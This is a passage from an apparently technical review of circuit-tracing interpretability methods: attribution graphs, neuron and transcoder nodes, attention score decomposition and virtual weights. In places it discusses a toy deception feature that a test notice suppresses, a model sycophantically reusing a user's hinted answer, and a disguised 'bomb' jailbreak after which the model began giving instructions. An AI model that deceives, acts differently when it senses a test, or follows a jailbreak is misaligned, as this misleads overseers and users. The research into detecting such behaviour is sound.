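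The names can be wrong as well. In the arithmetic study, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had often mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for "6 plus 9" for one for sums ending in 5, because that was what followed in the text. They expect the problem to be much worse for refusal features, which come in dozens of similar varieties. The boxes for "dangerous request" and "harmful request" may each contain features that do quite different things.

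Attribution graphs also show only active features by default, although a feature may be active because something that usually inhibits it is inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the "unable to answer" features are active on a question about the invented "Michael Batkin" requires knowing that the familiar-name features are inactive. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about Michael Jordan. Comparing prompts with and without the test notice would also help with the toy deception feature that the notice switches off, because the graph for a prompt without the notice would not show the inhibitor.

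### Using neurons as the nodes

Researchers train transcoders because they believe individual neurons are too hard to interpret to serve as nodes. If that belief is wrong, a graph can use the model's own neurons instead. It would then need no transcoders and no error nodes for the MLP layers, since the neurons account for each layer's entire output.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) revisited the subject–verb agreement tasks on which Marks and colleagues had found circuits of neurons to be far larger than circuits of SAE features. They argue that such comparisons used the wrong values, because they treated the numbers in the MLP's output vector as neurons after the second matrix had already mixed the real neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix in Llama 3.1 8B made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

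A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAE features. It needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in the experiments and gave noisy results. Like Anthropic's method, RelP holds attention patterns and normalization denominators constant during the backward pass.

RelP also corrects for multiplication. Each neuron in a modern MLP layer multiplies two numbers, and attributing the output by multiplying each number by its gradient counts the output twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the attributions are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12. RelP halves the gradients, so each attribution is 3 and the total is 6.

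To test a circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, and "nothing" means that they had replaced every node. About 200 neurons brought the score close to 1. Removing those neurons from the model also eliminated nearly all of its ability to choose the verb. In a chat version of the same model, the researchers found small sets of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, similar to a path that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku for "the capital of the state containing Dallas".

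These results overturn the earlier comparison for this benchmark, but its sentences follow four simple templates, and SAEs were the only learned features tested. Ameisen and colleagues had compared CLTs with neurons, setting weak neuron activations to zero, and the CLTs did better on every measure. Neither study tried to explain a safety-relevant feature with both kinds of node.

#### The claim that networks are "already clean"

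In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata makes a broader argument, proposing that superposition was the wrong explanation for most confusing neurons. Cammarata helped find the image-model example that first persuaded many researchers of superposition, and now thinks it was misread.

On this view, most neurons start with one job and gain related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate the neuron would make these jobs look unrelated. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. According to the essay, the percentages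 depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single job.

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

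Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. The descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the control was random text, which is much easier than closely matched passages. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions include some of the conditions that activate the neurons.

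#### What a neuron writes and what activates it

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Recalling a fact involved many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

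This finding is about what a neuron adds to the output on one occasion, which is different from what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is clear, but at least two quite different kinds of input activate it. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't include the name.

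A clear output is useful in an attribution graph because it makes the neuron's contribution to later nodes easy to interpret. But explaining why the John neuron is active poses the same problem as the two-route feature in the toy example. The graph for a prompt about password cracking would show only one of the routes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

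#### Objections to the neuron results

The first challenge is scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

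The same post also gives reasons to doubt Goodfire's 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6. Tigges and colleagues had left the expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The researchers have not yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6 or tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

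A graph with 286,000 nodes at each token would be useless, but nobody needs a graph that explains so much. That many nodes preserve nearly everything the model predicts, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for one behaviour. Even in a large model, a few neurons might be enough to cause a single activation, though nobody has yet shown this for refusal or deception features.

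Another objection, raised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that the Goodfire results depend on which texts the researchers tried. The post calls for tests on new patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, as well as on gibberish, system prompts and malicious requests. This gap is important for safety work because unknown causes are most likely to appear on unusual inputs. For example, a neuron with one clear function on ordinary text could have a different function on a jailbreak.

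The two sides may be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be good nodes for a graph even when the target, such as the refusal direction, is not a neuron. A researcher can take the target's encoder direction and compute how much each neuron contributes to it.

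### Tools for open models

Most of the software is public. The open-source library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs for several open-weight models, and Neuronpedia displays them in a browser. Anthropic has released a simplified version of its graph viewer. Arora and colleagues published the code for their neuron-based method in a repository called circuits, and Goodfire has an online atlas of neurons.

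The choice between a CLT graph and a neuron graph may depend on whether suitable transcoders already exist for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one H100 graphics processor, training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours, and training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours. Neurons need no such training, so starting with them takes less compute when a model is new or freshly fine-tuned. Where a CLT is available, its graph will usually be shorter, and a neuron graph of the same prompt can help explain the parts that the CLT graph represents only as error nodes.

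## Explaining why attention moved the information

An attention head often activates a feature by copying information from an earlier token. The amount that the head adds to the feature's total from that token is a product:

contribution = attention weight × effect of the copied information

An attribution graph holds attention weights fixed, so it traces only the information a head copies. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.9, the graph can include the features that supplied that information, but not the influence of the features that made the weight 0.9 rather than 0.1. Removing a feature that raised the weight could also turn the target feature off. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

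### Graphs without the deciding step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token, which is correct but doesn't explain why attention went to that token and not another. It probably went there because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", and the prompt ends with "Aunt" again. Researchers already knew of attention heads that continue repeated patterns this way, called induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph explains less here than older methods did.

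The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces Haiku's answer to the token "B" and to a feature on the tokens that follow it, but omits the step that picks out 1945. The researchers manually found three features that were active on correct options and used interventions to confirm that the features were important. They could only guess how these features directed attention.

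In another test, Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't work out that cosine, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph shows that it got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed this hint, Haiku's reasoning changed to match. But hints did not change its final answer when the problem required the square root of 64, which it can calculate. The graph therefore leaves out whatever determines whether Haiku uses a hint. The researchers suspected features for sycophancy or for using hints, but couldn't check whether these had directed attention to the user's answer.

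Refusal can depend on attention in the same way. In a jailbreak that disguised the word "bomb", Haiku spelled the word out at the start of its answer and then began giving instructions. Anthropic's researchers could make it refuse by activating a "make a bomb" feature on the word it had just spelled out. This worked only when they let the attention patterns change in response.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

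To determine where to attend, a head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at that token and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Queries and keys both come from the residual stream through matrix multiplication (after normalization), and an SAE describes the residual stream as a sum of features. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one at each token:

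score = Σ a_i × a_j × w_ij + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current token, a_j is the activation of feature j at the earlier token, and w_ij measures how well feature i's query matches feature j's key. Liu and Deng point out that w_ij depends only on the weights of the model and the SAE. A large w_ij has no effect on a prompt where either feature is off.

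Suppose an attention head helps answer the World War II question. Two features are active at the final token and two at "1945", with their activations in brackets.

| Final token | "Correct answer" (1.5) | "Year" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Choosing an option" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Assistant's turn" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2 |

The score is 3.8. At "1776" and "1865" the "correct answer" feature is off, so only the right-hand column remains and each scores 0.2. If these were the only three tokens, the weight on "1945" would be

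e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + e^0.2 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.95

Suppose the head adds 2 × its attention weight to a later feature for saying "B". Setting the "correct answer" feature to zero would lower that weight from 0.95 to 0.33, so the head's contribution would fall from 1.9 to 0.67, although the information available for copying had not changed. A graph with fixed attention attributes none of this drop to the "correct answer" feature.

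However, a feature can contribute to the score without being a reason for the attention. The "year" feature adds 0.2 at all three dates, so removing it everywhere would leave the weights unchanged. And if "correct answer" also became active on "1865", the weight on "1945" would drop to 0.49, even though the score for "1945" would still be 3.8.

Two features at each token make four pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 200 active features at each token, one head's score for two tokens would split into 40,000 terms, one for each pair. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the head computes 5,050 scores, which would split into about 200 million terms. Researchers therefore have to rank the terms and look at the largest.

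### Adding attention to the graph

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) used this decomposition to fill the gaps in Anthropic's graphs. The researchers first had to find out which heads carried each link. Information can pass between features several layers apart through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and linked only features in neighbouring layers, so that no link could pass through more than one head in sequence. They could then calculate each head's share of a link, which they call its head loading. The disadvantage is that links through MLP layers are not linear, whereas with transcoders they are.

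A researcher explaining a feature can use the head loadings to find the heads that brought in information from another token, then rank feature pairs by their contribution to those heads' attention scores. The researcher can trace the top features at both tokens next.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, without changing the information those heads copied. Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. When the researchers held the other heads' attention fixed, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

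In the multiple-choice question, the attention heads responded to "correct answer" features in the keys, and responded more strongly when features in the query indicated a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" features to a wrong option changed Haiku's answer. The researchers could only partly explain what activated those features on "1945", the correct option, because error nodes obscured the input from the question.

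Sometimes the choice of head matters more than the information it copies. Haiku answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The first prompt activated a feature for plausible properties, and the second activated a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from generic features on "banana", and the differences between those inputs did not explain the answers. However, different heads carried the inputs. One set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no. A graph with fixed attention could trace the two opposite features to much the same sources without showing the comparison that determined which one activated.

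The feature that attracts attention may itself have come from another token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a Haiku head that tends to link places that don't belong together. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. An Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key contributed most. An earlier head had written Zambian features at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

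Both studies examine one pair of tokens at a time. The method can calculate the scores for competing tokens, but researchers have to search them by hand to find a competitor that mattered. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of word position for later work. Their case studies do not include the hinted answer or any refusal.

### ACC++ and prompt-specific circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain attention without SAEs or transcoders. Their method, ACC++, improves on one that Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. It uses singular value decomposition to rewrite a head's score as

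score = Σ σ_k × (x · u_k) × (v_k · y)

where x and y are the residual streams at the current and earlier tokens. Each query direction u_k interacts only with its partner v_k, at strength σ_k, so the number of terms can't exceed the dimension of the head's queries and keys. The method relies on these directions corresponding to something meaningful. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few terms dominated the score only when the tokens contained relevant features. In Pythia, this concentration generally increased with training.

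ACC++ then explains one head's attention to one token:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLP layers and the token embedding.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's directions. Every result is a candidate "signal".
3. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals until the weight falls below a threshold.

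Repeating this for the heads that wrote the signals produces a circuit. ACC++ works with the attention weight after softmax, so it accounts for competition between tokens. Its circuits were typically 2 to 10 times smaller than those from the earlier method.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues applied ACC++ to unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2, the circuits formed two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of smaller groups according to the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

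The same GPT-2 head copied the correct name in both of that model's groups, but different signals directed its attention in each. When the correct name came second in the opening pair, four earlier heads marked it with a signal for "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the copying head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. Finding the same head in two traces therefore doesn't show that the same features directed its attention. In a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, although the languages shared many components.

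The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the circuits. A language model wrote them, and the researchers counted a signal as interpretable if a judge matched its description to strongly activating text more often than to random text, by a statistically significant margin. That is a low bar, and 63% of signals passed it in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and only 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ can also identify the MLP layer that wrote a signal, but not what caused the layer to write it. To trace a "correct answer" signal back to knowledge about World War II, a researcher would have to continue with transcoders or neurons.

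### Transcoders for queries and keys

Training features specifically for attention might leave fewer pairs to inspect. In 2024, researchers in the MATS programme took three layers of GPT-2 and trained one transcoder for queries and one for keys in each layer. They trained each pair of transcoders mainly to reproduce the layer's attention patterns, so that the transcoders could ignore information that doesn't affect attention. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, a layer had about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head. A second round of training removed more than 99.9% of these combinations, and the rest still reproduced the patterns well. One of the remaining feature pairs linked the names of months to numbers that might be the day. However, 80% to 95% of the features ended up never activating, and many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret.

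In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried a stricter design in which each query feature could interact only with the key feature with the same number, so 1,000 features on each side would give 1,000 pairs instead of a million. They struggled to reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. In nearly every version, about 1,000 features for induction accounted for almost all of the attention they could reproduce, and adding more features didn't help. They suspected that matching one query direction with one key direction is too simple to describe much of what attention heads do.

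Results from Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active heads, somewhat support this suspicion. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when the researchers gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, which makes its output easier to label, but where it attends still depends on many dimensions.

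Researchers can try Lorsa without training anything, because Neuronpedia can build graphs with Lorsa nodes for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each node, the site lists the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.

### Behaviour spread over several heads

All these methods are harder to use if several heads share one behaviour, because each head's score may cover only part of it. Jermyn and colleagues tested for this with multitoken transcoders, whose features move information between tokens through a learned combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that heads share features, but described all their results as preliminary.

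Finding a specific case has been harder. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. At about the same time or later, Goodfire reported that its method for dividing up a model's weights found matching query and key parts that extend across several heads of a small language model, including a pair that attends to the previous token. It is unclear whether this meets Luger and colleagues' standard, since the individual heads might also make sense on their own.

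Another option is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, penalised connections between tokens while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B 0.44%, and circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads. But a trace in the retrained model may not explain the original, which may have activated the same feature by a different route even if both models predict equally well.

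A single head can also have several unrelated behaviours. Luger and colleagues found one that attends between the parts of long words, between line breaks, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", which is a separate token. For individual years, the feature pairs matched a feature for the three digits in the query with one for "1" in the key, as expected. These pairs suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

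## From one prompt to a rule that holds across prompts

A pattern seen on individual prompts may not hold on others, as the attention head for years shows, so a general rule needs further evidence. Researchers can read a feature's connections from the weights, which are the same on every prompt, or trace the feature on many prompts and compare the results.

### Virtual weights

An edge in an attribution graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Part of this weight varies between prompts because it runs through attention heads. The other part runs straight through the residual stream at a single token and stays the same. Researchers call it the virtual weight, and for two ordinary transcoder features it is

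V = d_s · e_t

where d_s is the source's decoder direction and e_t is the target's encoder direction. The same formula works for SAE features, but it leaves out whatever the MLP layers between them do. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues add together its decoder directions for every layer before the target reads. Suppose a source at layer 5 writes to layers 5, 6 and 7, and the dot products with the encoder direction of a target at layer 8 are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. The virtual weight is 0.6, so whenever the source's activation is 2, it adds 1.2 to the target's total by this path.

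Virtual weights worked well in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 two-number sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for outputting a number that ends in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". This is a general rule, since it covers sums that nobody traced individually. Outside such a narrow subject, they found most connections between features hard to understand.

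### Interference

The main obstacle is interference, which here means large virtual weights between features that never occur together. It happens because there are far more features than dimensions. If 30 million earlier features had random directions in a 4,000-dimensional residual stream, about 47,000 of them would have a cosine similarity above 0.05 or below −0.05 with any given encoder direction.

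Training may do little to prevent this. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), training a simple kind of SAE with identical encoder and decoder directions pushes features apart only if they are active together. The result concerns features within a single SAE, but it may explain why large overlaps can persist between features that are never active together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the problem by training a tiny network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The same comparison would be a convenient test for large language models, but few researchers can train one twice.

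The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines interference in a trained one-layer transformer by expanding its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

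Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's output raised its prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. But helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a researcher can't separate them by keeping the largest ones. There were also more helpful weights than parameters in the original model, which is far too many to read one by one.

In one example, a feature was strongly active only on newline tokens, yet its largest positive input weights came from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token was small, and the most negative weights came from whitespace tokens on which the feature was weakly active. The position weights were misleading because a second path, through attention, nearly cancelled their variation, so the two paths together contributed a roughly constant amount. Someone who read only the direct weights would have concluded that the feature detects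 position.

### Weighting by co-activation

To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

weighted connection = V × mean(a_s × a_t) / mean(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, and the means run over a large text collection. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. The fraction is zero if the two features are never active together.

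The toy deception feature from earlier, which has a threshold of 1.0, shows what this does. The collection contains 1,000 stories that activate it at 0.2 and two assistant turns that activate it at 0.3, each following a question about the assistant's goals. Suppose each source is a feature with an activation of 1 when present, and that a feature for chess openings also has an accidental connection to the deception feature.

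| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation with the target | Weighted connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about deception | 1.2 | 0.997 | 1.196 |
| Chess opening | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's turn | 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Question about goals | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Test notice | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The chess feature correctly drops out, even though it has the second-largest positive weight. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the weighting to their game-name feature, it removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

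Unfortunately, the weighting also drops the test notice, because the more strongly a feature inhibits its target, the less often the two are active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting misses important inhibitors. A researcher can look for them by listing the most negative virtual weights before the weighting is applied, then checking texts where those sources are active and the target is off, such as a deception story with a test notice. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers used a counterfactual measure for some weights, partly to account for inhibition.

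The weighting also makes the assistant-turn route look almost 600 times weaker than the story route, although the assistant-turn route activates the feature more strongly when it occurs. The result depends on the text collection as much as on the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that weighting turned many extremely small virtual weights into strong connections because the features were often active together.

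A rule about ordinary text can leave out interference such as the chess connection, but a claim that nothing else activates the feature has to account for it. A chess opening alone adds 0.9, which isn't enough to activate the toy feature. A chess opening and a question about goals together add 1.5, which would activate it at 0.5, more strongly than anything in the collection. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think these weights probably matter less for alignment than the useful ones, but they say the idea "warrants serious scrutiny".

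### Reading activating tokens from the weights

Virtual weights trace a feature's activation to other features, which then need explaining too. Researchers can avoid this if the feature's encoder direction matches the embeddings of particular tokens. Liu and Deng checked for such matches across whole SAEs. They counted a feature as matching if its ten best-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and embedding and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. A language model judged the token lists without seeing these classifications and largely agreed with them.

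Such matches nearly disappeared after the first third of Llama-3.1-8B, so this method can't explain a safety feature in the model's middle layers. The researchers set the cutoffs for a match using an early layer, but moderate changes to the cutoffs produced a similar decline. A bomb-making request and a history lesson may contain the same words, and by the middle of the network a feature can respond to the difference between them.

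In Google's Gemma 2 models, matches became common again in the last layers, but these matches may identify words that a feature promotes instead of words that activate it. This is because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score outputs, and its SAEs' encoder and decoder directions are similar.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, get further by passing descriptions from layer to layer. Their method, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature as follows:

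1. Score every token against the feature's encoder direction and keep the few with unusually high scores.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run each candidate token through the model and keep those that activate the feature.

The last step removes candidate tokens that appeared only because of interference. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from existing labelling methods, and producing them required neither a text collection nor a language model. But features that depend on context, including most of those a safety researcher would want to trace, get no reliable token description because their candidate tokens fail the check.

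Some effects of context can also be read from the weights, at least in the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention broadly and depend little on token content. The softmax denominators of these heads stay close to their average on similar text, so the paper measures them on one "calibration text" and then treats the heads' combined output as a linear summary of the surrounding text. With this method, it finds first-layer neurons that respond to properties of that text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The approximation would not work for heads that select tokens by content, such as those that attend to the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

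### Grouping traces by their causes

When weights alone are not enough, the alternative is to trace the feature on many prompts and sort the traces. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this with a second method, CircuitLens. They sample 100 texts across the feature's range of activation, favouring rare strong activations, and record the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most on each. They then measure how similar two traces are:

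similarity = contributors in both traces / contributors in either trace

If two traces share three of their five distinct contributors, their similarity is 0.6. A clustering algorithm groups similar traces without a preset number of groups, and a language model describes each group separately, then combines the descriptions.

This suits the two-route feature better than a label based on the texts alone, because stories and assistant turns would have different contributors and so form different groups. However, to reduce noise, CircuitLens first discards any contributor that appears in too small a share of the traces. If the sample contained the two assistant turns and 98 stories, a 5% cutoff would remove the contributors that distinguish the assistant turns. A researcher worried about a particular setting should sample it deliberately, for example by taking half the texts from conversations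 in the deployment format.

#### The modes of a neuron

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire sort the causes of individual neurons' activations in a similar way. They trace which upstream neurons drive a neuron's activation and which downstream neurons use its output, and call the result a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits from different texts into modes. Two texts on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both.

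To evaluate the descriptions that AI agents had written, the researchers gave them to a judge model, which predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage and estimated its activation on each token. Where the neuron was highly active, these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. This is a demanding test of whether a description captures when and how strongly a neuron is active. It does not directly test the upstream account, since a description can predict activations correctly even if the subcircuit it proposes is wrong.

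Some of what a neuron responds to is easy to miss. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and the steam technology of the period. Rare modes are a bigger problem for a general rule. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. If such a mode accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 traces has a 63% chance of containing at least one example. At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. Even if the sample does contain an example, one is too few to form a cluster. Missing the mode hardly matters for a Colorado neuron, but a deception feature could have a rare mode that is active only when the model itself is deceiving someone.

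### Learning connections by regression

Tracing each prompt separately takes a lot of computation. Yin and colleagues skip the traces and estimate connections from activations alone. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs a large set of texts through the model once and records the SAE features at an earlier and a later layer. It then predicts the later features from the earlier ones:

minimise ‖Z_later − AᵀZ_earlier‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A)

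Each Z is a table of feature activations on all the texts, and A contains the strength of every possible connection. The second term penalises connections, so most strengths become zero. Later layers can't affect earlier ones at the same step, so we know the direction of each connection in advance.

On a benchmark of 16 artificial circuits and one real task, CircuitLasso recovered the known connections about as accurately as attribution patching did, in much less time. Those tests used the model's own components. The evidence that CircuitLasso works on SAE features is weaker, because there is no comparable set of known connections to check the results against.

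Yin and colleagues describe the result as a map of which components depend on which others, and do not present the connections as measurements of cause and effect. Suppose a feature for making bombs and a feature for how-to questions are nearly always active together in the texts, but only the first activates a later danger feature. Both would predict the danger feature almost equally well, so the regression might keep the wrong one. Adding history lessons about bombs and how-to questions about cooking would help, but adding more texts of the same kind would not.

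Regression has one advantage over co-activation weighting: it includes texts on which the target is off. If the data contain deception stories both with and without test notices, regression can give the notice a negative connection. But in those stories the notice lowers the toy feature's activation only from 0.2 to 0, so the estimate would be −0.2 instead of −0.8, and the penalty might remove it. A researcher looking for inhibitors should therefore predict the target's total before the threshold is applied, because that total can fall below zero.

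A linear prediction also has trouble with causes that work only in combination. In the toy example, an assistant's turn and a question about goals activate the feature together, but neither does alone. Yin and colleagues offer a nonlinear version and report that it usually finds similar connections but takes more compute.

### How much the traces have in common

All of these methods assume that traces of similar prompts share something worth summarising. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this for circuits behind a model's answers. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, using five models. Each circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 10% of the available units. The researchers defined a task's shared circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of its examples, and measured two things:

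- Consistency is the average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the shared circuit.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own shared circuit, minus the average loss from removing the shared circuits of the other tasks.

They repeated the measurements with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and RelP.

| | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
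| Consistency, heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Consistency, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same attention heads and MLP layers appeared in nearly every example of a task, but they also appeared in the circuits of unrelated tasks, and removing them damaged the model's performance generally. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but few recurred across examples. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

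Neurons may have low consistency partly because the circuits are so large. Each circuit contains ten per cent of the model's neurons, which is at least 22,900, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement. Most of the neurons in such a large circuit probably have tiny scores, and their ranking may be close to random. But Li and Subramani also tried circuits a tenth as large, and neurons were still far less consistent than heads and MLP layers. The few neurons that did recur were important, since removing them usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random neurons.

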